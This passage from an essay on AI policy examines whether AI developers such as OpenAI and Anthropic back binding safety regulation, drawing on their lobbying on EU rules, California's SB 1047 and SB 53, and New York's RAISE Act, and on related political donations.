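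Lobbying is a good test of whether a developer accepts the duty, because a company can praise safety in public while opposing a binding rule in private. TIME's 2023 article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* used documents the magazine had obtained to show that OpenAI had lobbied the EU the year before. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. OpenAI might have been right about GPT-3, which was weak by later standards, but the argument would also have weakened the rules for GPT-3's successors.

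OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, before any of the scandals of 2026, it endorsed a later California bill, SB 53, which is the clearest example of a developer supporting a corrective law without being under pressure. But Anthropic gave up little by doing so, because it already did most of what SB 53 required and the law would make its rivals do the same. Gallagher adds that Anthropic then complied by writing a new document much thinner than its voluntary policy, so that the state could hold it to less than it had promised the public.

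Political donations are harder to attribute to a company. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor, but he gave as an individual. In February 2026, Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates on the other side. Someone who thinks the RAISE Act closes a gap should see Brockman's donation as a breach of Heath's rule, even though the company didn't make it, because a duty on the firm would mean little if the people who run it could fund the law's defeat themselves.

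On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Senators and state officials were already asking about the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was under pressure when it made the call. The call could still be sincere, but much depends on what the national rules would replace. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. A weak federal law that displaced SB 53 would give OpenAI much of what it asked for then.
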